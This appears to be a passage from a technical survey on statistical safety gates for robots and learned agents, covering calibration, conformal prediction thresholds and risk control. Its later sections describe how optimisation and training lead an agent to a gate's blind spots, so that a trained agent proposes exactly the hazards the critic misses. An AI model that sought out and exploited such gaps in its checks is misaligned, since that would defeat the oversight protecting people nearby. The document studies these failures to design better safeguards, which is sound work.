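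Distribution shift usually makes calibration worse. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from one camera image whether a small physical car would soon stray too far from the centre of its track. They tested it in four conditions absent from its training data. They also measured AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher safety score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Chance gives 0.5, and the network scored 0.94 in normal conditions.

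| Condition | ECE, original forecasts | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, adjusted for unfamiliar input | AUROC, original forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Blur | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Noisy steering and throttle | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Processing delays | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

Ordinary temperature scaling helped only a little because it applies the same correction in every condition. The method in the fourth column averages predictions over slightly altered copies of the image and raises the temperature when the input looks unfamiliar, which moves forecasts towards 50%. Its average error across the four shifts was 0.116, about the same as its 0.121 in normal conditions. However, a forecast near 50% mainly means that the network can no longer tell safe cases from unsafe ones, so a gate with a 2% threshold would refuse almost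 everything in the dark.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the calibration error under heavy cloud (0.403 compared with 0.400). Engineers can sometimes correct for a shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this works only if the same input carries the same risk as before and the original data cover every kind of new case. Wet floors violate the first condition if the critic can't detect the water, and a new kind of obstacle violates the second.

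A stable calibration error doesn't guarantee that a predictor still catches failures either. In Shithil and Liu's USB task, unfamiliar objects and rearranged cables raised SEVI's ECE only from 0.07 to 0.09, even though its critic missed more than twice as many failed runs.

### Whether a ranking is enough

A gate with one threshold uses only the order of the scores, so halving every score and the threshold doesn't change its decisions. One could therefore argue that a gate needs only a good ranking and a cautious threshold, not probabilities.

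A predictor can rank risks well and still give inaccurate probabilities. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a collision predictor for a simulated robot arm with and without a penalty for miscalibration. Removing the penalty raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.04 to 0.14 but lowered the AUROC, which measures ranking, only from 0.88 to 0.87. The robot may take only actions that pass fixed rules about geometry, speed and stopping distance, and the learned score only orders those actions, so a calibration error can lead to a poor choice among them but can't make a forbidden action acceptable.

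Without such rules, engineers can set the threshold from error rates. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* for a monitor on robots whose neural networks turn images and instructions into movements. The monitor's failure score need not be a probability. They choose a threshold at which the monitor catches enough failures early and raises few enough false alarms on recorded runs. The data are much easier to collect than for a forecast of 0.0001, because a miss rate depends only on hazards, which engineers can produce deliberately in a simulator or with cheap objects. Some miss-rate guarantees also set the threshold this way, without calibrated probabilities.

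But when failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if error rates are low, so error rates alone don't determine whether an alarm is worth acting on. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calculate a bound on the probability of failure after an alarm, which depends on how often the robot fails at its current task.

Ranking actions by probability of harm also fails when their stakes differ. Suppose a software agent can delete a draft, where a mistake is 10 times as bad as a refusal, or send a payment, where a mistake is 10,000 times as bad. The threshold is then 10% for deletions and 0.01% for payments. If both actions have a 1% chance of harm, the gate should allow the deletion and refuse the payment. A single threshold strict enough for payments would block nearly every deletion.

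The designer could give each type of action its own threshold. This works if each type has enough recorded hazards and the stakes within a type are similar. But payments can be any size, so the right threshold depends on the amount, and the gate needs a probability of harm to compare with that threshold.

Probabilities are therefore most useful for small and moderate harms that vary in severity. To show that a kind of action falls below a 1% threshold, a developer needs about 300 harm-free cases of it, which many developers could collect. For catastrophic harms, the formula still gives the right threshold, but few developers will have enough data to show whether an action falls above or below it. A miss rate measured on deliberately collected hazards is easier to support for these harms, although it applies only to hazards like the ones collected.

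## Bounding the miss rate with conformal prediction

A developer who has collected hazards can use them to choose the gate's threshold. *Conformal prediction* does this with a proven limit on the average miss rate. Its usual purpose is to put a margin of error around a prediction, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces the method to several decades of work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to warning systems for drivers and robot operators by calibrating on dangerous cases alone. The same procedure works for a gate.

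### Setting the threshold

Suppose a critic scores each proposed action, and higher scores mean more danger. The developer chooses a risk level δ, which is the miss rate that the gate should not exceed on average, and then takes four steps:

1. Collect n hazards that played no part in training the critic.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
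4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at or above it.

With 99 hazards and δ = 0.05, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

The proof needs the hazards to be exchangeable, meaning that the calibration hazards and the next hazard could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Line up all 100 scores, the 99 from calibration and the new one, and suppose that no two are equal. The new hazard is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. The gate misses it only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it in one of the five lowest positions. The probability of this is 5/100. In general,

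**probability of missing the next hazard = k/(n + 1) ≤ δ**

Ties can only lower this probability, because the gate refuses an action that scores exactly the threshold.

The developer has to finish training the critic before scoring the calibration hazards. A critic trained on them would probably score them higher than new hazards, which would make the threshold too high. Hazards from the same episode also resemble each other, so Mootz and colleagues took only one from each of 598 recorded episodes in their maze experiment. At δ = 0.02, k is ⌊11.98⌋ = 11, and the bound is 11/599, or about 1.8%. Their three gates all had miss rates of about 2%, which is consistent with the bound given sampling error.

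### Why any score works, and what a bad one costs

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even for a critic that outputs random numbers. At δ = 0.05, on average 5% of such numbers fall below the threshold, so the gate accepts 5% of hazards, as guaranteed, but also only 5% of safe actions. A better critic has the same guaranteed miss rate and a lower refusal rate.

Mootz and colleagues measured this by training the same kind of classifier on different information about the maze. The table shows the share of safe actions that each classifier refused.

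| Information the classifier received | δ = 0.002 | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity only | 84.0% | 78.0% | 55.6% | 36.5% | 8.2% |
| Planner's latent | 66.8% | 55.5% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Latent from a separate safety encoder | 28.0% | 24.7% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |

The first classifier has the same guarantee as the others, although it had no information about the block that could be in the ball's way. Even a classifier that received the block's exact position refused 25.9% of safe actions at δ = 0.02, more than the separate encoder did, probably because it had not learned to use the position as effectively.

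### How many hazards the guarantee needs

If k is zero, no calibration score can serve as the threshold, and the gate has to block every action. The developer therefore needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration hazards, which is 19 for a 5% miss rate and 999 for 0.1%.

A cleverer procedure would not help much. Luo and colleagues prove that, with n hazards, any rule that relies only on the order of the scores must refuse at least 1 − (n + 1)δ of safe actions. That is half of them with 9 hazards and δ = 0.05, and 90% with 99 hazards and δ = 0.001. They conjecture that the same limit applies to every other rule. They recommend collecting about 50% more hazards than the minimum, or about 30 for a 5% miss rate. Most of their experiments used about 50 hazards, and in many of these fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a false alarm.

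A 5% guarantee needs only nineteen hazards because the 5% is an average over every calibration set that the developer might have collected.

### The miss rate of one particular gate

A developer has only one calibration set, and the miss rate it produces may be higher than the promised 5%. With exactly 19 hazards in the set, the threshold is the lowest of their 19 scores. If none of the 19 is among the 10% of all hazards that the critic scores lowest, the threshold lies above that whole group and the gate misses more than 10% of hazards. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. By the same reasoning, the chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The average is still 5% because other calibration sets give much lower miss rates.

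Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the full distribution. If the hazards are independent draws and no scores are tied, then

**true miss rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)**

At δ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the miss rate across calibration sets is 4.8 percentage points with 19 hazards per set and 0.7 with 999. This result requires more than exchangeability.

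A developer who wants a guarantee about one particular gate can collect more hazards and keep the lowest score as the threshold. With 59 hazards, the chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

| Risk level δ | Fewest hazards for the average guarantee | Chance that the miss rate is over 2δ with that many | Fewest hazards for 95% confidence in one gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13.5% | 59 |
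| 1% | 99 | 13.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 13.5% | 2,995 |

Luo and colleagues give a much higher estimate of how many hazards this stronger guarantee requires, proportional to 1/δ². They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is loose when misses are rare. At δ = 0.05, it gives about 600 hazards, but 59 are enough according to the Beta distribution. The stronger guarantee therefore requires about three times as many hazards as the weaker one, which seems well worth it when a miss could injure someone.

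### The miss rate in one particular situation

A gate can stay within its overall miss-rate limit and still miss one kind of hazard much more often, as two of the gates in the maze did with the block. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

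Statisticians call the overall guarantee *marginal coverage* and a guarantee for every situation *conditional coverage*. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate this result for prediction intervals. If the inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage at every input without such assumptions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

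Similar reasoning applies to a gate with a guaranteed miss rate of at most 5% in every situation, whatever the distribution. For any situation in which the proposed action is safe, there could be a second world that is identical except in a tiny region around that situation, where the same action is a hazard. If the region is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly contain no case from it. The data then look the same in both worlds, so the gate behaves the same in both. To meet the guarantee in the second world, the gate must refuse the action at least 95% of the time, so it must refuse about as often in the first. This holds for every safe situation, so the gate is no more useful than one with a random critic.

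Real risks usually change more smoothly than this, but a guarantee that relies on smoothness needs a limit on how fast risk can change, much as the sampling proofs for barrier functions needed a Lipschitz constant. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that instead assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

A developer could ask for a weaker guarantee, such as a miss rate of at most 5% in every group that contains at least 10% of hazards. Calibrating the whole gate to a miss rate of 0.5% would achieve this, because even if every miss fell in a single group of that size, the gate would miss only 5% of the group. Barber and colleagues prove for prediction intervals that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size. The stricter calibration raises the minimum number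 of hazards needed for calibration from 19 to 199. In the maze, it would raise the share of safe actions refused from 19.5% to 55.5% with the planner's latent, and from 11.4% to 24.7% with the separate encoder.

### Calibrating within groups

The guarantee is much easier to achieve if the developer names the groups in advance. With 19 hazards from wet floors and 19 from dry floors, a household robot can have a separate threshold for each group and an average miss rate of at most 5% on each. When groups overlap, such as wet floors and rooms with children, the gate can apply the strictest threshold among the groups a case belongs to. Barber and colleagues prove that a slightly more cautious version of this rule works for prediction intervals. They also show that the intervals stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. If the collection is too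 complex, the method does no better than calibrating everything to a much stricter level.

The gate must be able to identify which group a case belongs to before allowing or blocking an action. A robot that cannot detect water cannot apply a threshold for wet floors. The developer can still calibrate on wet-floor hazards separately and apply the stricter of the two thresholds everywhere. This protects both groups but causes unnecessary refusals on dry floors. A group that nobody identified in advance has only the overall guarantee.

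### The miss rate over a whole mission

The guarantee applies to one hazard at a time. A delivery robot that meets 20 hazards a day and misses each with probability 5% will miss one a day on average. To keep the chance of any miss in a day below 5%, whether or not the misses are independent, the developer would have to set δ to 0.0025, which requires at least 399 hazards for calibration.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, because every decision uses the same threshold. If the calibration set happened to produce a poor threshold, the miss rate is too high for every robot in the fleet. Hazards on the same trip also tend to be alike. Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee is therefore more useful to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, than to a company with a large fleet. In two sets of real driving data, they found little correlation between failures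 of their warning system, but the theorem does not limit how strong that correlation can be.

### Weighting misses by the damage they do

A miss rate counts a chipped cup and a scalded child equally. *Conformal risk control*, an extension that Angelopoulos and colleagues include in their textbook, bounds the average loss instead. Suppose each missed hazard causes a loss between 0 and B, and each refused one causes none. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

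**(total loss from missed calibration hazards + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target average loss**

The extra B allows for the next hazard, which could cause the largest possible loss. If every miss has a loss of 1, this rule gives the same threshold as before. With 99 calibration hazards, B = 1 and a target of 0.02, the misses can have a total loss of at most 1, such as one miss with a loss of 1 or ten with a loss of 0.1 each.

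For catastrophic harms, B dominates the formula. If the worst loss is 10,000 and the target is an average loss of 1 per hazard, the developer needs at least 9,999 calibration hazards, even if the gate misses none of them.

### Checking learned reachability values

The experiments so far calibrated classifiers. Researchers have also used conformal prediction on learned safety values, whose errors are otherwise hard to bound. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* tests a DeepReach network on a nine-dimensional problem in which three cars must not collide. Lin and Bansal took a region that the network labelled safe, sampled 3,684,118 starting states from it, and simulated each one under the network's own controller. The cars collided in 731 of the simulations. If N is the number of simulations and k now stands for the number of failures,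 then

**share of the region that is safe ~ Beta(N − k, k + 1)**

With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of this region is safe.

An earlier method could certify a region only if the sample contained no failures, so a few bad states could rule out a large region. Allowing some failures made the certified region about 45% larger, while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal also retrained their networks on the simulated outcomes. For a rocket landing while avoiding no-go zones, retraining produced a sizeable region that met a 99.99% target, which no region of the original network had met.

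The resulting confidence limit is the standard binomial limit for a count of failures, so when the threshold is already fixed, conformal prediction gives the developer the same answer as counting. The 0.02% is a share of the states labelled safe, not a miss rate. If unsafe states made up 1% of the state space, the same errors would amount to about 2% of all unsafe states. The simulations also had no disturbances, whereas a reachability proof covers the worst disturbances that the model allows.

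Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, used conformal prediction to decide when a learned backup policy should take over. In their simulation, a car overtakes another while a third approaches in the opposite lane. They trained five safety values, each with its own backup policy, that differed only in their random starting weights. For 10,000 states, each from a different run, they measured how far the predicted value exceeded the value the backup policy achieved. They subtracted a high quantile of these errors from every prediction, and the backup policy took over whenever the result was zero or less.

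| Gate, at a risk level of 6% | Margin subtracted | Runs with a collision or a car off the road, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| All five, choosing the safest model at each step | – | 2 |

The model with the largest margin had the most failures. A larger margin makes the backup policy take over earlier, often far from any other car, in states that were rare in its training. For the same reason, a stricter risk level did not always reduce failures, although 50 runs are too few to show a clear trend. The theorem bounds how often the learned value overestimates what the backup policy can achieve, but it does not improve the backup policy. Changing the threshold also changes which states the car visits, so the calibration states may no longer be representative.

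Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second check: they run the finished system from start to finish many times and count the failed runs. This bounds the failure rate over a whole mission, including failures of the backup policy, as long as the test runs and real missions draw their starting states from the same distribution. The bound can be loose. The combined gate failed in 2 of 50 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence.

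### Thresholds that adapt during use

The steps of a single drive are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability by adjusting a working risk level after every step:

**δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + λ(δ − errₜ)**

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome at step t fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast the working level adjusts. With δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the range, and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error.

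If the level drops below zero, the method predicts an unlimited range, which no outcome can fall outside, so the level rises again. A similar limit applies above 1. Because the level cannot drift far outside the interval from 0 to 1, the errors and successes have to balance, and after T steps the average error rate is within

**(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + λ) / (λT)**

of δ. Starting from δ₁ = 0.2, this is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

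The result holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. But such methods give no guarantee at any single step, as Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*. All the permitted errors could come in a row on a dangerous stretch of road.

The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right, which a gate cannot easily get from hazards. If the gate refuses an action, it never observes what would have happened, and if it allows a hazardous one, it may learn of the error through an accident. The designer can instead have it learn from a quantity that it observes at every step. Huang and colleagues used the distance to the nearest vehicle on a simulated highway. Their gate predicts this distance three steps ahead, adds an adaptive margin of error, and switches from a fast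 driving policy to a cautious one when another vehicle might come too close.

The policies were trained at 20 to 30 m/s and then allowed speeds of up to 50 m/s. Runs ended after a collision or 40 seconds. The fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average alone and 34.9 seconds with the gate, which lowered its average speed from 36 to 25 m/s. A neural network that received the margin as an extra input and learned how to respond lasted only 20.1 seconds, so a simple switching rule worked better. The gated average was still below 40 seconds, which means that some runs ended in collisions. The theorem doesn't bound collisions, only errors in the distance forecasts.

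*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the idea to a learned safety value that takes camera images as input. The paper's method, ACoFi, predicts the safety value of each proposed action and compares it with an updated value once the next image arrives. If the value often drops by more than the current margin, the margin grows and the backup policy takes over earlier.

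They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Gate | Steps per run with a negative learned value | Steps per run under the backup policy | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi used the backup policy about as often as the fixed threshold did, but at better moments. However, the car reached about four-fifths fewer goals with any of the gates than without one.

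The guarantee limits the long-run share of steps on which an accepted action leads to a state that is unsafe *according to the learned value*. The first column of the table uses the same criterion, so it does not show how often the car hit anything. If the learned value is wrongly high both before and after an action, ACoFi records no error and its margin does not grow, even as the car approaches an obstacle. Huriot and colleagues argue that errors in the learned value can be assumed to accompany real changes in safety. A developer would have to test this assumption against actual collisions, for example in a simulator, before treating δ as a limit on harm.

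## How gating and optimisation change the cases the gate sees

A conformal guarantee covers hazards like the ones the developer collected. But a gate changes what the agent does, and so which hazards come up. This is *feedback-induced distribution shift*, a difference between calibration and use that the system itself causes. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes how deploying a predictor f produces a distribution of cases D(f), under which a guarantee calibrated on a fixed distribution may not hold.

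### Refusals send the agent elsewhere

Suppose a household robot usually carries things across open floor and occasionally squeezes through a gap behind the sofa. Open floor accounts for 90% of the hazards in the calibration data, and the gate misses 1% of those. The gap accounts for the other 10%, and the gate misses 40% of those. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, which meets a 5% limit.

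Once the gate starts refusing risky routes across the open floor, the robot's planner uses the gap more. If half of all hazards now occur in the gap, the miss rate is 20.5%, even though the critic and the threshold haven't changed. The backup policy can have a similar effect. A robot that stops whenever someone approaches often has to start moving again with a person right beside it, a situation that may be rare in data recorded without the gate.

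The developer can record new hazards with the gate running and recalibrate, but the new threshold changes the robot's behaviour again. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) looks for the least cautious threshold that still meets a risk limit when deployment changes the data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* studies the point at which repeated retraining converges. The number of calibration cases needed there grows with 1/(1 − L)², where L measures how strongly the system shifts its own data. An L of 0.5 multiplies the number by 4, and an L of 0.9 by 100.

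Adaptive thresholds respond faster, but the agent must be able to return to familiar conditions. To limit errors when the agent's own actions affect the data, Huang and colleagues assume that running the cautious policy for long enough brings the error rate below the target. Slowing down may achieve this on a highway, but it may not help a robot that is already stuck.

### Choosing from many candidates

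Many planners generate dozens of candidate actions and pick one that passes the gate. Suppose 100 of the candidates are hazardous and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. So a gate that stops 95% of hazardous candidates almost always leaves this planner at least one that it could pick.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one critic scores all the candidates and many of them are nearly identical. If the candidates form ten groups of ten, and the critic errs on all or none of each group, the chance of accepting at least one hazard falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If it errs on all 100 or none, the chance is only 5%. The expected number of accepted hazards is still five, but with fully correlated errors the gate accepts all 100 in one situation out of 20, and asking the planner for another similar candidate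 won't help.

As with the delivery robot's 20 hazards a day, dividing the risk level by the number of hazards keeps the chance of missing any of them at or below 5%, however the errors are correlated. With 100 candidates, this requires at least 1,999 calibration hazards.

The developer needs far fewer calibration cases if each situation counts as one case. The developer runs the planner in each recorded situation, finds the hazardous candidate with the lowest danger score, and calibrates on these lowest scores. With 19 such situations, the chance that any hazard passes in the next one is at most 5% on average, however correlated the errors are. But the threshold will be stricter, and the developer needs a simulator or some other way to tell which candidates are hazardous. The result also holds only if the planner keeps generating candidates in the same way.

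Selecting the candidate with the lowest predicted risk also makes that prediction too low on average. Suppose every candidate has a true 5% chance of causing harm, and the critic's estimates are correct on average, with errors normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest of ten estimates averages about 1.9%, and the lowest of 100 averages about zero. A gate with a 2% threshold would refuse any particular candidate 93% of the time, but it would accept the lowest-scoring of ten about half the time and the lowest-scoring of 100 almost always.

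Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control* that it gets worse over time, because optimisation moves the agent towards cases with little data, where the estimates have larger errors to exploit. Picking the lowest estimate is still usually better than picking at random, but it is a mistake to treat that estimate as unbiased, because picking the lowest favours estimates that are too low.

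### Training against the gate

Training can lead an agent to the gate's errors, which a planner comes across only by chance. Suppose the gate misses one hazard in 10,000, and that hazard is a shortcut. If training rewards speed, an agent that finds the shortcut will take it more and more often. The gate's miss rate is still 0.01% on the original hazards, but it may approach 100% on the hazards that the trained agent proposes.

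*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same effect in planners that search inside a learned model. The search tends to select actions with the most favourable predictions, even when those predictions are wrong. A plan's predicted harm can therefore be within a limit that its real harm exceeds.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) measured this gap in simulated robots trained to complete tasks while keeping harm, such as collisions, below a limit. The robots learned from a model's estimate of this harm. The model was fitted to comparisons between pairs of runs and labels marking runs as safe or unsafe. With a standard model of this kind, the true harm exceeded the limit on five of six tasks. The table shows the three navigation tasks.

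| Task | Limit | True cost after training on the true cost | After training on the standard learned cost | After training on the improved learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The researchers say the standard model learns to rank runs but underestimates the cost of the worst ones, the rare runs in which one collision leads to several more. Their improved version raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs further above the limit.

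So some of the excess probably came from the model already underestimating the cost, rather than from robots exploiting its errors. Another test points more directly to the change in the robots' behaviour as a cause. When the researchers trained the improved model only on data collected in advance, without new labels for the robots' latest runs, the true cost rose to 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both above the limit.

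Measuring real harm during training may not prevent that harm if the cost model fails to predict it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions, one safe and one harmful but more rewarding. The cost model has no examples of the harm, so it predicts zero cost for both. Each time real harm occurs, the training procedure raises the penalty on predicted cost. But the penalty multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the agent keeps choosing the harmful action while the penalty grows without limit.

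Errors in a learned safety score can also make an agent too cautious. In a planning test in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), random noise in the safety margins made a simulated agent stop short of its goal. One possible reason is that every step of a plan has to look safe, and noise makes at least one step of a long plan look unsafe. By contrast, when the planner's model of motion had the speed wrong by 80%, the agent broke the safety limits in three of five runs.

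### Capping the change in behaviour

Prinster and colleagues limit how far an agent may depart from behaviour that the developer already accepts. Their method, Conformal Policy Control, starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is within the developer's tolerance, and a new policy π₁ that someone has optimised for performance. The *likelihood ratio* π₁(a)/π₀(a) is how many times likelier the new policy makes action a. The method caps this ratio at β:

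**capped policy(a) is proportional to min { π₁(a), β × π₀(a) }**

Suppose a robot can carry a pitcher slowly, at normal speed or fast. The safe policy chooses these speeds 80%, 18% and 2% of the time, and the new policy 20%, 40% and 40%. With β = 1, the capped policy takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each speed, which gives 20%, 18% and 2%. These add up to 40%, so they are rescaled to 50%, 45% and 5%. The rescaling can make an action more than β times as likely as under the safe policy. Here it makes fast carrying 2.5 times as likely.

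To apply the cap, the robot can draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability β divided by the action's likelihood ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. If it refuses the action, it draws again. Fast carrying has a ratio of 20, so with β = 1 the robot accepts it 5% of the times it is drawn. The cap is therefore a gate that refuses actions because they are unusual, without predicting whether they are harmful.

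To choose β, the developer needs a record of what happened under the safe policy. Suppose it contains 800 slow trips with 4 spills, 180 normal trips with 4 spills, and 20 fast trips with 2 spills. The developer gives each trip a weight w, which is its likelihood ratio or β, whichever is smaller. This makes the record resemble what the capped policy would do. The estimated risk is

**(sum of w × loss + β × B) / (sum of w + β)**

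where B is the largest possible loss. As in conformal risk control, the extra term allows for the next action, here with the largest weight it could have. If a spill is a loss of 1, the results are as follows.

| Cap β | Slow | Normal | Fast | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the safe policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 29% | 59% | 12% | 3.2% |
| 20 (the new policy) | 20% | 40% | 40% | 6.9% |

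The developer raises β from the safe end and stops just before the estimate exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2%, the developer stops at about β = 1. Without the extra term, the new policy's estimate would be 5.0% instead of 6.9%. The difference is large because the record has only 20 fast trips, and each counts 20 times.

### What the guarantee assumes

The choice of β depends on the same data as the risk estimate, so the optimizer's curse could return here. Starting from the safe end helps, but the proof also needs the chosen β to be stable. Let ε be the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. Prinster and colleagues prove that

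**expected loss ≤ tolerance + max { tolerance, B − tolerance } × ε**

With B = 1, a tolerance of 2% and an ε of 0.01, the bound is almost 3%. With a tolerance of one in 10,000, the same ε gives a bound of about 1%, a hundred times the tolerance. Severe harms require low tolerances like this, so β would have to be extremely stable.

The developer also needs a policy whose true risk is within the tolerance, and must be able to calculate how likely each policy is to take each action. Any action the safe policy never takes stays forbidden, however large β is, because the record contains no evidence about it.

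A more serious restriction for robots is that the distribution of situations must stay the same. The cap accounts for different actions in the same situations, but not for new situations that those actions lead to, such as more trips behind the sofa. A developer could treat a whole trip as one action, but the likelihood ratios of its steps would then multiply together. If each of 100 steps is 10% more likely under the new policy, the trip's ratio is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, and under a modest cap the trip would almost always be refused.

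### Three tests of the method

Prinster and colleagues first tested the search from the safe end without changing the policy. They used about 4,900 medical questions with answers from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another model had split the answers into separate claims. The task was to choose a confidence threshold for keeping claims, so that only a limited share of those kept were false.

A stricter threshold can raise the share of kept claims that are false. If an answer contains a false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true claims with confidence 0.8 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.65 keeps all three, and a third of them are false. A threshold of 0.85 keeps only the false one. Standard conformal risk control does not cover such cases, because it assumes a stricter setting never increases the loss. For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the new search kept the average false share at or below the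 limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

The second test used the cap itself. A learning algorithm repeatedly chose which record to add to its training data, and some records were forbidden. The algorithm favoured records for which its predictions were uncertain, and these were often forbidden. On three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, the cap kept the rate of forbidden choices to the 20% target while prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors ended up lower than without the cap.

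In the third test, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic version of the search for useful proteins. A sequence was invalid if certain symbols followed one another. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences rose to over 80% as the researchers trained the model on its own results. The cap kept this share within the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without the cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

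These results are encouraging for minor failures, such as an invalid sequence that wastes one evaluation. Tolerances of 20% or 60% are far too high for a gate on a car. In the second and third tests, the researchers also created the rules about forbidden choices themselves.

### From average risk to one deployment

Like the standard conformal guarantee, this one holds only on average, so a particular deployment can exceed the tolerance. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit how often that happens. For example, the developer could require at least a 90% probability that the chosen policy's risk is at most 2%.

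The method estimates the risk of each policy on a fixed list of candidates. It then estimates the largest amount by which any of these estimates could be too low, and adds that amount to all of them. If this allowance is large enough, every policy whose adjusted estimate is within the tolerance also has a true risk within it. The developer can then pick the best performer among those policies without the optimizer's curse.

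To find the allowance, the researchers multiply each recorded case's contribution to the error by a random number and note the largest total error on the list. They repeat this many times and, for 90% confidence, use the 90th percentile of those largest errors.

The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the probability approaches the promised level as the number of rounds grows. It sets no limit for the early rounds, when data are scarcest. The proof also assumes that every policy gives every action some minimum probability and that the policies change less and less over time. Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee does not limit how high the risk could be in the 10% of cases it does not cover.

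Guo and colleagues also point out that the original method's guarantee requires exact weights. These become impossible to compute over many rounds, so the original experiments used approximations. Their own method uses a different approximation, and they found its error to be small.

They tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and multiple-choice questions about safety. It had the lowest risk of the methods compared on all three, and met the tolerance about as often as intended. But the multiple-choice test used a sequence of policies fixed in advance, so it involved a shift but no feedback. On the medical claims, the original method kept more true claims but exceeded the limit too often to meet the stronger requirement.

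### When other people react

Conformal Policy Control assumes that the world responds to a given action as it did before. This may not hold for pedestrians, who react to what a car has been doing. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who steps away from an approaching car, more strongly the closer it comes. The car's predictor did not account for this reaction, so the car added a conformal margin meant to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs.

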